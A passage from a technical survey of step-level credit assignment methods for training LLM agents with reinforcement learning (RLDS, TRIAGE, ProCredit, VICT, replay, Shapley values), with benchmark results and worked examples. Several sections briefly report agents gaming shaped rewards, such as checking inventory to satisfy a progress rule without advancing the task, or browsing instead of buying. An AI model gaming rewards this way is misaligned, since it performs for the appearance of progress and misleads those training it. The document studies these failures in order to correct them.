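The RLDS method has the agent grade each subtask from 1 to 5, then splits the run's reward in proportion to each grade minus one. Suppose the first run gets a 1 for gathering and a 5 for interpretation, and the second gets the reverse. The first run's 0.4 goes entirely to interpretation, and the second's goes entirely to gathering. If the group contains only these two runs, the average share for each subtask is 0.2. Subtracting that average gives the good subtasks +0.2 and the bad ones −0.2. The agent also names the step that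 decided each subtask, and the credit is strongest around that step. Since the shares must add up to the original reward, the agent can't raise its total by grading itself generously.

RLDS beat GRPO by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld, a simulation of such experiments, and by 9.8 on FrozenLake, a navigation game. On two research and question-answering benchmarks, the difference was within the noise. The subtasks in those benchmarks tended to go well or badly together, so there was little for the split to correct. RLDS also lets the agent retry failed runs and trains it on the successful retries, so the split may not account for all of the gain.

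### When every run fails

If all eight runs fail, every verdict is 0 and so is the average, which makes every advantage zero. The agent learns nothing about the task from that group, even if one run was one click away from passing. GiGPO, SALT and Self-Credit don't help, because they rely on differences in reward. RLDS can't help either if the reward is zero, since there is nothing to split. When all eight runs pass, the agent also learns nothing under GRPO, but GiGPO can still favour the actions that reached the reward sooner from the same state.

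This is a common problem for agents that are new to a task. If a run needs ten subtasks to succeed and each has a 0.9 chance, only about 3% of groups of eight runs contain no pass. With thirty subtasks, about 71% do. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first training iteration, every run failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop.

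Their solution is to get a separate opinion on each step. They use Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers yes/no questions with a probability. For every step, they ask whether it made progress towards completing the task. The credit for a step with probability p is

credit = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the probabilities over all the steps in the group. The algorithm multiplies this credit by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary advantage. In the first ALFWorld iteration, the average probability was 0.15. Picking up an object averaged 0.37 and actions with no effect averaged 0.06. If σ were 0.2, their credits would be about +1.1 and −0.45, even in a group where every run failed.

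On ALFWorld, adding this credit to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0%, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in rooms not seen in training. Fan and colleagues didn't train the decision model for these tasks, but they gave it a good deal of help. In the ALFWorld question, they explained that searching a new place counts as progress and that returning to an old one without a reason doesn't. The log also includes whether the run passed. Even so, the scores didn't simply follow that verdict, which explained only 7% of their variation in an analysis of early training, compared with 39% for the type of step.

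Fan and colleagues tried a simple rule that scored a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 iterations, it succeeded in 11.4% of the test runs in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO.

The decision model's scores caused a similar problem on WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average while searches scored 0.46. Comparing all steps with each other therefore taught the agent to browse. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 of 128 attempts within three iterations. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches, which raised success from 59.1% to 72.2%.

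The paper's title is a strong claim for a study of one small model on two simulated benchmarks. A subtask can also make progress without being correct. In version two of the refund run, a decision model might well rate "read the first page of orders" as progress, since it produced the orders the agent needed.

### Useful exploration and wasted actions

Giving every step equal credit systematically penalises useful exploration in failed runs, such as finding the right file before editing it badly, and rewards wasted actions in successful ones, such as clicking the same option twice. TRIAGE tries to correct both errors by having a language model label each step with one of four roles. The model sees up to five steps before and after the one it is labelling, but not whether the run passed or failed.

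Each role has a fixed value. TRIAGE multiplies this value by 0.2 on ALFWorld and WebShop and adds the product to the GRPO advantage. The table shows the result when two of eight runs pass.

| Role | Fixed value | Credit in a passing run | Credit in a failing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress, such as taking the object the task needs | +1 | +1.93 | −0.38 |
| Useful exploration, such as opening an unsearched container | +0.5 | +1.83 | −0.48 |
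| No progress, such as a harmless extra move | −0.1 | +1.71 | −0.60 |
| Regression, such as a wrong purchase or a pointless repeat | −0.5 | +1.63 | −0.68 |

These corrections are small enough that a pointless repeat in a passing run still gets far more credit than decisive progress in a failing one. TRIAGE then rescales the credits across the whole batch, but this doesn't change their order. The roles matter most in a group where all the verdicts are the same, because the ordinary advantage is then zero and the sign of the credit before rescaling depends entirely on the role.

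Small corrections can still add up when the same mistake occurs often. Regressions made up about 48% of the audited steps on ALFWorld and 43% on WebShop. With Qwen2.5-7B, TRIAGE scored 87.5% on ALFWorld and GRPO scored 79.6%. Removing the regression penalty lowered TRIAGE's score to 81.4%, while removing the exploration bonus lowered it only to 85.8%.

Training with an inaccurate judge made the agent worse. To test the judge, two annotators labelled 135 steps from 18 runs, and a third settled their disagreements. The default judge, Qwen3-8B, had an F1 of 86.1% at finding regressions in successful runs when it reasoned before answering, but 29.2% when it answered immediately. Training with the immediate answers lowered success to 76.8% on ALFWorld and 65.4% on WebShop, both below GRPO's results.

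The four roles may also be more useful than a single score. When the same judge rated each step from −1 to 1, success was 84.8% on ALFWorld and 72.1% on WebShop, compared with 87.5% and 77.2% with the four roles. The ALFWorld gap is about the size of the variation between training runs, so the WebShop result is better evidence.

### How much does finer credit help?

Four of these methods have results on both ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the success each paper reports, first with GRPO and then with the finer method.

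| Method | Model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8% → 86.7% | 56.8% → 65.0% |
| SALT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 81.8% → 85.2% | 72.2% → 74.7% |
| Decision model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.3% → 90.0% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| TRIAGE | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.6% → 87.5% | 70.1% → 77.2% |

You can't rank the methods from this table, because GRPO's score varies between papers by more than most of the gains. With the same 1.5B model, GRPO scored from 66.3% to 81.8% on ALFWorld, partly because the papers trained and tested it differently. The paper on VICT, which uses the individual checks inside a verifier, compares several methods more directly in its results table.

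GiGPO has the strongest support of the four, since other teams have reproduced its advantage over GRPO on these benchmarks. Fan and colleagues measured a gain of 20 points on ALFWorld and 7 on WebShop, and *TRIAGE* reports gains of about 8 and 4 with the larger model.

The WebShop scores may be too high. Fan and colleagues found that in the widely used training code, 91% of the goals in a validation environment were also among the training goals of a given training group. When they kept the test goals separate from the training goals, their method still beat GRPO, by 77.0% to 69.2%, but they trained each method only once.

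Most of this evidence is about whether the trained agent completes more tasks, which tests the credit only indirectly. An agent can improve even if many of its steps get the wrong credit, as long as the errors average out over training. A developer who wants to store one subtask from one run would learn more from how often the credit for a single step is right, and *TRIAGE* checks that directly for only 135 steps.

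## Can the checks inside a verifier be traced to individual steps?

Many verifiers test several facts and then report one number. The verifier in the refund run, for example, confirms six refunds and the total in the email. In *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, each verifier is a list of small executable checks that return 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product. One failed check makes the product 0, so an agent that misses one of six refunds gets the same verdict as an agent that does nothing. A developer who keeps the individual results can tell these two runs apart, and may also be able to trace the difference to particular steps.

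### Rerunning the checks after every step

The simplest approach is to run the checks during the run as well as at the end. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, rerun them after every step and define progress as the share that pass, leaving out any check that passes before the agent has done anything. Each step then earns

reward = 0.5 × (progress after the step − progress before it)

A step that undoes earlier work gets a negative reward, and a step that only reads data gets zero. The method calculates a step's credit by adding up the step's reward, all later rewards and the final verdict, then subtracting the average of these sums over every step of every run of the task. It also adds a run-level advantage, as in GRPO, based on the verdict and the total progress.

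The refund run has seven checks, and five of them pass in version one. The table shows the sums before subtracting the average.

| Step | Version one (fails) | Version two (passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Any step before the first refund | 0.36 | 1.50 |
| Fifth refund | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| Sending the email | 0 | 1.07 |

Reading the orders earns nothing directly, but it has the highest sum in each run because all the progress comes later. For the same reason, the comparison that missed the sixth duplicate gets as much credit as any other step in version one. It looks bad only next to version two, where the comparison that found all six duplicates has a sum of 1.50.

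Ma and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld. When progress was credited to individual steps, the 4B model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 66.3% for GRPO and 67.5% for the best method that used only the verdict. With the 35B model, the lead over the best such method was only 0.2 points. When the total progress was instead added to each run's score, without crediting individual steps, the 4B model completed 65.4%, so for that model the gain came from crediting progress to the step where it happened.

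ProCredit gives every check the same weight, even if some facts depend on others. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a graph of these dependencies. Its method has a setting that ranges from just counting the completed facts to ignoring any fact that depends on a broken one.

### How VICT links checks to steps

Rerunning the checks shows when a fact changed, but not which earlier step uncovered the information behind it. VICT, the method from Li and colleagues that uses the checks inside a verifier, records both. It works as follows:

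1. A developer splits the verifier into atomic checks, such as "the price is under $40", and writes down which checks depend on others. Each check can be satisfied, unsatisfied, unknown or violated.
2. A program confirms that the checks, when combined, reproduce the original verdict. It tests this on ordinary runs and on runs with deliberate changes, such as a wrong final location for an object. If a group of checks fails this test, VICT doesn't use it.
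3. For each check, the program looks for steps that changed the fact, revealed evidence about it, made it final (as a purchase does) or broke a rule. It links those steps to the check.
4. It searches for a small set of checks, called the core, that explains the outcome. If the run did better than its group's average, it looks for checks whose failure would have lowered the score. If the run did worse, it looks for checks whose repair would have raised the score. This involves editing the check results and recalculating the score, not running the agent again.
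5. It measures how much each check in the core matters by leaving it out, compares the result with other runs in the group, and divides the credit among the linked steps.
6. If the checks are unreliable, the search finds no core or no step has a link, the correction is zero and the step keeps its ordinary advantage.

The search adds at most eight checks, together with the checks they depend on. It stops adding them once the change in score is at least half the difference between the run's score and the group average, then drops any that aren't needed.

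The final advantage of a step is

final advantage = base advantage + λ × clip(correction, −c, c)

The base advantage is the one that GRPO gives to the whole run. The clip function replaces anything above c with c and anything below −c with −c. By default, c is the 95th percentile of the absolute base advantages, and λ is

λ = 0.5 × median |base advantage| / median |correction|

This makes a typical correction about half as large as a typical base advantage. The median presumably covers only the steps that had a correction, because those were fewer than a fifth of the total and the median over all steps would be zero.

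Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a WebShop customer who wants a blue, XX-large tuxedo shirt for less than $40. The agent opens the page of a cheap T-shirt, selects blue and XX-large, and buys it. The purchase gets a negative correction because the product is wrong, and the two option clicks get positive ones. These signs are schematic and do not come from a training run.

### VICT on the refund run

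Suppose other attempts at the refund task passed, so version one has a negative base advantage. Its checks look like this:

| Check | Result | Step that changed the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The five identified duplicates have refunds (five checks) | Satisfied | The refund call for each order |
| The sixth duplicate has a refund | Unsatisfied | None |
| The email has the correct total | Unsatisfied | Sending the email |

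The run would still fail if only one of the two unsatisfied checks were repaired, so the core contains both. The agent never attempted the sixth refund, so no step changed it. But the email step wrote the wrong total, so it receives extra blame even though it added up its list correctly.

The agent made the decisive error in its reasoning, when it compared orders by account, item and price. That step changed nothing in the database and revealed no new evidence, so it keeps the same penalty as every other step in the run. The result would be somewhat better if the shop's tool took all the refunds in one call. VICT could then assign the blame for the missing order to that call, as it does in the paper's example of an exchange request that leaves out a keyboard. But the call would still only be acting on the flawed comparison.

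In version two, all seven checks pass, and if any one of them failed, the overall result would be a fail. The search can therefore stop after one check and the checks it depends on, and only the steps linked to those checks get extra credit. If one of those steps is the request that revealed the orders, reading only one page gets extra credit, because no check covers a second page.

Li and colleagues claim only that a credited step is eligible for credit, meaning it has a recorded link to a check that affected the score. They don't claim the step caused the outcome, and they warn that redundant steps can receive credit.

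### Does tracing the checks help?

The table shows VICT's results with Qwen2.5-1.5B, next to those the paper lists for other methods.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| SALT | 85.2% | 74.7% |
| VICT | 91.0% | 81.7% |

Li and colleagues probably copied the GRPO, GiGPO and SALT figures instead of retraining the models, which makes the comparison less direct than it looks. The GRPO and GiGPO figures are identical to those in the GiGPO paper, and SALT's to those in its own paper. GRPO alone did much better in SALT's setup, so VICT's gain over GRPO might be much smaller there.

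The ablations are better evidence because they reuse the same checks and change only the rule that turns them into credit. Li and colleagues ran them with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Links shuffled at random | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Credit only for actions that finalise something | 86.1% | 75.4% |
| Credit for the nearest related step before the check | 88.0% | 77.1% |
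| Direct reward for every satisfied check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT without links | 89.2% | 78.7% |
| VICT without the core search | 90.4% | 80.1% |
| Full VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

Shuffling the links keeps the number of credited steps the same but loses nearly all of the gain, so it matters which steps get the credit. But rewarding each satisfied check directly gives about two-thirds of the gain over GRPO. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the checks at all, and the tracing adds about five points.

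Li and colleagues also audited the split verifiers. The checks reproduced at least 99.7% of the original verdicts on ordinary runs and 98.6% on deliberately altered ones. Of the checks that affected the outcome, 92% were linked to a step on ALFWorld, 89% on WebShop, and 87% and 85% on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The high agreement shows that VICT uses the verifier accurately, but its results are still only as good as the verifier.

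These results come from small models on old test environments. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, WebShop from 2022 and ALFWorld from 2021. With the newer Qwen3-8B, VICT also beat the best competing method on τ-bench, scoring 56.6% against 51.3% on retail tasks and 45.1% against 40.0% on airline tasks. VICT hasn't been shown to help a frontier model on runs of a hundred steps.

VICT also needs code for each environment to expose the verifier's checks. This code took 118 to 238 lines and 6.5 to 11.5 hours to write, and it must be updated when the verifier changes. That is manageable for a company that trains on a few environments, but less so for one with thousands of differently written verifiers. Training also took 12% to 17% longer on ALFWorld and WebShop. VICT isn't suited to a judge's verdict, because a judge has no executable checks to expose.

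### Counting subtasks that the agent later undid

Suppose an agent correctly refunds an order, then cancels the refund by mistake. ProCredit gives credit for the refund, then removes that credit when the agent cancels the refund. The agent still completed the refund subtask, though.

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, count such subtasks. One agent, the proposer, explores an environment, invents a task and carries it out. Whenever it completes a subtask, it saves the state of the environment as a reference. A second agent, the solver, then attempts the task without seeing those references. Its reward is 1 if its final state matches the proposer's. Otherwise,

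reward = subtask states reached at any point / number of subtasks

The program compares the references with every state the solver passed through, so a subtask still counts as completed if later changes undo it. For subtasks that only look something up and don't change the state, the proposer saves the call and its return value, and the solver has to reproduce both.

Explorer-Zero can identify which subtasks a failed run completed, but it still rewards the run as a whole, so every step gets the same advantage. The main benefit of rewarding completed subtasks is that failed runs can get different rewards. If failed runs were equally likely to complete zero, one or two subtasks, the chance that eight of them all got the same reward would be 3 × (1/3)⁸, or about 0.05%. With a pass-or-fail reward, the chance would be 100%.

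A 30B Qwen3 model trained with Explorer-Zero, without any human-written tasks, completed 59.7% of AppWorld's standard test tasks. The same model reached 62.7% when trained on AppWorld's own tasks, and 51.9% with the strongest other self-play method. Removing the subtasks lowered Explorer-Zero's result to 45.8%. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of partial rewards, because removing subtasks also removes the proposer's bonus for declaring them, which changes the tasks it invents.

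A reference state is also reliable only when the task description matches it. If the proposer refunds five of six duplicates but describes the task as "refund all duplicates", a solver that refunds all six gets the lower reward.

### Separating the search from the answer

In research tasks, an agent can find the right document and misread it, or find nothing and answer correctly from memory. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately checks whether any search result contained the gold answer and whether the final answer matched it. It then adjusts the credit for three parts of the run. The table shows the coefficients; positive ones raise the credit.

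| Run | Searches up to the first hit | Other searches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found, answer right | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Evidence found, answer wrong | +0.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| No evidence found, answer right | – | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| No evidence found, answer wrong | – | 0 | 0 |

The penalties for a right answer without evidence apply only if the document collection contains the answer. If it doesn't, the method leaves the run out of the update, since answering from memory was reasonable.

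A correction can be at most 10% of the run's advantage, multiplied by the coefficient. In a failing run with an advantage of −0.58, a search that found the evidence is still penalized, but its advantage can rise to about −0.55, while the wrong answer's can fall to about −0.64.

Such a small change can matter because GRPO's credit for a search can cancel out across runs. A search that finds evidence gains credit from runs that answer correctly and loses credit from those that don't. If the model answers just as well from memory, these gains and losses cancel, and training no longer favours finding evidence. The correction for a useful search is always positive, so it doesn't cancel across runs.

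This seems to solve a real problem. After ordinary training with Search-R1, a standard recipe for search agents, a 3B model got more questions right on Bamboogle, whose questions require several facts. But the share of its correct answers supported by evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. Over seven benchmarks, Grounded Credit Assignment raised that share from Search-R1's 76.9% to 93.4%, and exact-match accuracy from 37.4% to 43.1%. A 30B model's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 52.6%. GiGPO came within a point of the 3B result, mainly because it scored unusually high on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. On the other six benchmarks, it was 5.3 points behind on average.

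Counting a search as successful if its results contain the gold answer is crude. A page can mention the right name without supporting the claim, and "yes" or "no" rarely appears as evidence for a yes/no question. The test also needs a gold answer for every training question. Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge could assess the evidence instead, but they haven't tried it.

### Steps that touch no check

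A check on a database detects only steps that change the database. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a check misses on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. In 98% of runs, all the measurable progress came in a single turn, usually the final database update. But success needed five to eight tool calls in sequence, mostly to look up details such as the customer and the order. In every successful run, the final update used order and product numbers that those lookups had returned.

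They then trained Qwen3-14B on the same runs in several ways and scored it on new tasks by the conditions it met in the final environment, with 1 as the best score.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail only | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, credited equally to every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, credited to the turns where it occurred | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, credited to random turns | 0.513 |

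Crediting the turn that made the progress was no better than crediting a random one, and both were worse than crediting every turn. When a run depends on eight turns, crediting only one leaves out too much. The experiment covers only one training update, repeated four or five times, so it can't show what happens over hundreds of updates. Still, it's a good reason to be cautious about crediting only the steps that make a check pass.

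The methods above avoid the worst of this problem. VICT adds its correction to the ordinary advantage, so lookups still receive their share of the run's credit. It can also link a lookup to the evidence that the lookup revealed. ProCredit credits earlier steps for later progress. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar scheme and found it did as well as crediting every turn equally.

*Credit Where It Matters* (2026) goes further by tracing how information flows between the commands of an agent that works in a terminal. A command that writes to a file gets credit for the share of its lines that reach the final result. A command that reads a file gets credit from the useful writes it supports, and gets less credit the further the read is from the write. This method would credit reading the list of orders only if the refund commands visibly use that list. A decision in the agent's reasoning, such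 as which columns to compare, leaves no such trace.

### Matching the agent's calls to a reference

A developer who has a reference run as well as a verifier can credit lookups directly. *MatchTIR* (Qu, 2026) pairs the agent's tool calls with the calls in a reference solution to maximize their total similarity, then rewards each paired call based on how similar it is to its match. A later method, *PACT* (2026), builds on the same rewards.

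But several pairings can be equally good. Suppose the reference solution requests the list of orders once, and the agent makes the same request at steps 3 and 20. Pairing the reference request with either one gives the same total, but the choice determines which step gets the reward.

In *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026) tested how often this matters. They generated 800 runs with MatchTIR's released 4B model and calculated every optimal pairing. Of the 495 runs with more than one call, 93 had ties that noticeably changed the reward of at least one call. These 93 runs came from 20 groups, each consisting of attempts at a single task. In 14 of the 20 groups, the choice of pairing changed the sign of some step's credit. When they repeated the test with different tasks, they found sign changes in 14 of 22 groups.

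MatchTIR's code breaks ties in favour of earlier calls, although the stated objective does not require this. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order in which the code received the calls, the total reward stayed the same but credit moved towards later calls.

These reversals depend on a multi-turn setting that the paper on MatchTIR describes but the public quick-start code disables by default. With the quick-start settings, 6 of 20 groups had a reversal, and none of 7 groups did after Zhang and colleagues excluded identical calls and tool errors. They didn't train a model on the alternative pairings, so nobody knows whether the ambiguity makes the final agent worse.

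Training may average out some of these arbitrary choices, but a developer who uses one pairing to decide which step to store doesn't get the benefit of averaging. A cautious rule is to keep credit only if it has the same sign under every optimal pairing. In the original 800 runs, this rule kept 76% of the non-zero credits in the affected groups.

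## Can rerunning part of a run show which steps mattered?

In version one of the refund run, the decisive error was in the agent's reasoning, which the verifier couldn't check. To test that step, a developer can restore the situation just before the agent compared the orders, have it compare them another way, and let it continue to a new verdict. If the new run passes, the comparison may have been to blame. But agents make some of their choices at random, so the run might have passed on a second try even without the change.

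### Measuring what a step contributed

To allow for that randomness, the developer continues the run many times after each action. The contribution of the action is the difference between two averages:

contribution = E[R after the action taken] − E[R after the alternative]

R is the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and E is the average over all possible continuations from the same restored situation.

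A step's contribution means little unless the developer states the alternative it is compared with. Suppose continuations of version one pass 10% of the time when the agent repeats its original comparison, because it occasionally notices the shared delivery address later, and 90% of the time when it also compares addresses. Compared with checking addresses too, the original comparison contributes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Compared with refunding nothing, which never passes, it contributes +0.1.

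A step's contribution also depends on which agent finishes the run. A more careful agent that double-checks its list might pass 80% of the time after the original comparison and 95% after the better one, which shrinks the contribution from −0.8 to −0.15. Chenchen Zhang's survey of credit assignment therefore defines contribution in terms of the alternative, the policy that continues the run, the number of steps it may take and the verifier. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions, in practice the model and its settings.

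Researchers choose the alternative in different ways. Shah has the agent choose again from the same situation. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model propose several corrections of a step in a failed run, and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to a pass. Under that rule, a step can be counted as responsible only because a rerun passed by luck. If reruns pass 20% of the time whatever the agent does at that step, the chance that at least one of five passes is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

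Repeating the original action guards against this. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated back office where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The researchers restore a failed run, replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action, which they call a placebo, and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. They asked 13 models to choose a step and a replacement for each of 62 failures, and the best model's choices raised success by 51.3 points over the placebo. Effects this large are easy to detect, partly because the researchers kept only failures that rarely turned into passes when the agent repeated its own action.

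A successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced step caused the failure. In version one, a developer could leave the flawed comparison alone and replace the email step with a refund for the sixth order. The agent might then add up all six refunds, send the correct total and pass, even though sending an email wasn't a mistake. Canale and Soulis therefore claim only that their score measures whether an intervention works.

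Shah also warns that choosing again at one step changes the random choices after it. Suppose the agent compares addresses in half of its attempts. If a developer restores version one at the start and has the agent choose its first action again, half of the new runs pass because the agent compares addresses later in those runs. The harmless request for the first page of orders then looks responsible for the original failure. But repeating that same request also gives a 50% pass rate, so its contribution is zero.

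### Why a log isn't enough

Replay can measure a step's contribution if it meets the conditions in Zhang's survey. It must restore everything that affects what happens next, and both actions being compared must be possible in the restored situation. The continuations from both actions must share the same policy, step limit, verifier and rules for randomness. The average difference between the two sets of continuations is then an unbiased estimate of the step's contribution. Its errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far off.

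A log gives no such guarantee. The survey constructs a case in which nobody could tell from the logs whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose a shop has two refund tools, A and B, and a hidden setting that is on in half the runs. The agent's software uses tool A when the setting is on and tool B when it is off, but the log doesn't record the setting. Every run passes. The table shows two shops that would both produce these logs.

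| | Setting on, agent used A | Setting off, agent used B | Contribution of A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | A passed, B would have failed | B passed, A would have passed | +1/2 |
| Shop 2 | A passed, B would have passed | B passed, A would have failed | −1/2 |

Suppose a setting is on in half the runs at each of two shops. In shop 1, tool A always works, but tool B works only when the setting is off. In shop 2, tool B always works, but tool A works only when the setting is on. If the agent uses A when the setting is on and B when it is off, every run passes and the logs look the same in both shops, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. A developer could tell the shops apart by restoring a run with the setting on and trying tool B, which would fail in shop 1 and pass in shop 2.

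The developer wouldn't need to know about the setting, as long as the restored copy included it. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses this property by replaying from saved states of a simulator, so no model has to work out the hidden details from the text.

GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state in existing runs, without restoring anything, and *SGR-OPSD* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) does much the same. We can interpret the result as an action's contribution only if we assume that nothing outside the matched state affected both the agent's choice and the outcome. The hidden setting in the two shops violates that assumption.

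The comparison can still be good enough for training. Liu and colleagues combined it with feedback from a copy of the model that had been given a plan. A 7B model trained this way had a success rate of 85.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 78.2% with GRPO.

### The earliest error and the point of no return

Even with perfect replay, people can disagree about which step to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, blame the earliest decisive error, the first mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, they blame the second agent, because the run could still have recovered until then.

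The refund run shows the difference if we add a review. Suppose the agent makes its flawed comparison at step 12, and at step 15 it is supposed to check the list against the delivery addresses but skips the check. Its chance of passing might change like this:

| Point in the run | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Before the comparison | 80% |
| After the flawed comparison (step 12) | 50% |
| After the skipped review (step 15) | 0% |

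The earliest decisive error is at step 12, but failure became inevitable only at step 15. A developer can use step 12 to improve the procedure for finding duplicates, and step 15 to decide when to abandon a run and start again.

Real annotators have disagreed in this way. *AgentRx* (2026) discusses a run in which an agent couldn't open some documents at step 3, and the original dataset's annotators blamed that step. The system recovered, though, and the *AgentRx* annotators blamed a later failure, in which another agent saved a file to the wrong path and the steps after it relied on data that didn't exist. Judges are also sensitive to the definition. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), telling a judge to blame an omission on the point where the agent gave up moved its average choice in one set of runs from 28% to 73% of the way through a run.

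Zhang and colleagues' definition of the earliest decisive error also assumes that after a mistake is corrected, the later actions adjust to be correct too. Taken literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive, because an agent that made no further mistakes would finish the task. Replay with the original agent is a stricter test, since that agent can make its later mistakes again.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restored 47 failed coding runs at many points, let the agent continue from each one, and recorded how often it passed. The drops in pass rate from one point to the next divide the blame among several steps. In the example above, step 12 accounts for 30 of the 80 points lost and step 15 for the other 50. They call the step with the largest drop the "decisive step", which here would be step 15 rather than the earliest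 decisive error.

No number of continuations can prove that failure is inevitable, so Shen and colleagues place the point of no return at the first step from which they can be 95% confident that the chance of success stays below 15%. If the agent fails in all 24 continuations, the upper limit on its chance of success is about 10%, which meets that threshold.

Each failed run took an average of 331 continuations. Few tasks were suitable, because the agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. If an agent never solves a task, its chance of passing is close to zero from the start, so no step can lower it much. Shen and colleagues used failures from the 21 tasks that the agent solved two to six times.

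The measurements were useful for deciding when to restart. In a calculation from the recorded runs, restarting whenever a fresh attempt was more likely to succeed than continuing raised expected success from 44% to 57%, and real restarts confirmed the advantage. Occasional reruns seem to help less with finding the step that people would blame. When Chen and colleagues let a judge rerun the system to check its initial diagnoses, the judge's agreement with the annotators' choice of step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

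### Crediting subtasks that overlap or depend on each other

So far, each test has changed one step and left the earlier ones alone. This can give odd results when several parts do the same job. Suppose two searches each find the answer to a question. If the agent skips only one of them, the run still passes, so each search seems to have contributed nothing. Skipping one part at a time is called leave-one-out, and the "Contributed" column in the table of refund subtasks uses it.

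Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit differently. Imagine adding the subtasks to the run one at a time. Each earns the change in the expected verdict when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order. For subtask i in a run with n subtasks, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

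The sum covers every set S of the other subtasks, |S| is the number of subtasks in S, and v(S) is the expected verdict when only those subtasks take place. The values always add up to the verdict with all the subtasks minus the verdict with none.

| | v with neither | v with one | v with both | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches that each find the answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
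| Identifying duplicates and issuing refunds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Whichever of the two searches is added first changes the verdict from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. With identifying and refunding, the verdict changes from 0 to 1 when the second of them is added. Each subtask comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so all four values are 1/2.

A developer who deleted every subtask with a leave-one-out score of 0 would delete both searches and break the run. Shapley values prevent that mistake, but they are the same for two interchangeable subtasks as for two essential ones. Leave-one-out scores distinguish these cases, so they are still useful to someone who wants to shorten a procedure.

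Leave-one-out has gone wrong in this way on real agent teams. In one case from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the reference method gave three agents scores of 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. *SkillShapley* (2026) compares Shapley values with leave-one-out on the parts of a written skill. In its three tasks with exact Shapley values, deleting the highest-valued parts lowered performance faster than deleting the parts that leave-one-out ranked highest.

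Computing exact Shapley values requires a result for every combination of subtasks. The four subtasks of the refund run have 16 combinations, but a run with 20 steps has more than a million. Researchers usually test a sample instead.

Skipping a subtask also requires choosing what replaces it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) considers a random action, an action from a fixed reference policy, and another draw from the agent's own policy. An ordinary competent step earns credit against a random action because it is better than chance, but against another draw from the agent's own policy it earns credit only if it was better than what the agent usually does.

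They also try to separate skill from luck. In their example, the agent's first move leads to one of two branches. The last move determines the reward on one branch, and a coin toss determines it on the other. An agent that wins the coin toss should get no credit for its last move, and their method gives it none. They tested the method in small, simple environments, not on language models that operate software.

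### Removing steps from a successful run

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, use deletion to find wasted steps in successful runs. The test works as follows:

1. Delete one step, starting from the beginning of the run.
2. Also delete its dependency set, meaning the later steps that have become impossible. For example, the agent can't take a knife from a countertop if it never went there.
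3. Replay the remaining recorded actions. If the run still passes, label the deleted steps redundant and leave them out. If it fails, label the step being tested necessary and put the deleted steps back.
4. Repeat with the next step that has no label yet.

In one ALFWorld run, the task was to put a clean knife on a side table. The table shows the results.

| Steps | Actions | Label |
|---|---|---|
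| 0–1 | Go to drawer 1 and open it | Redundant |
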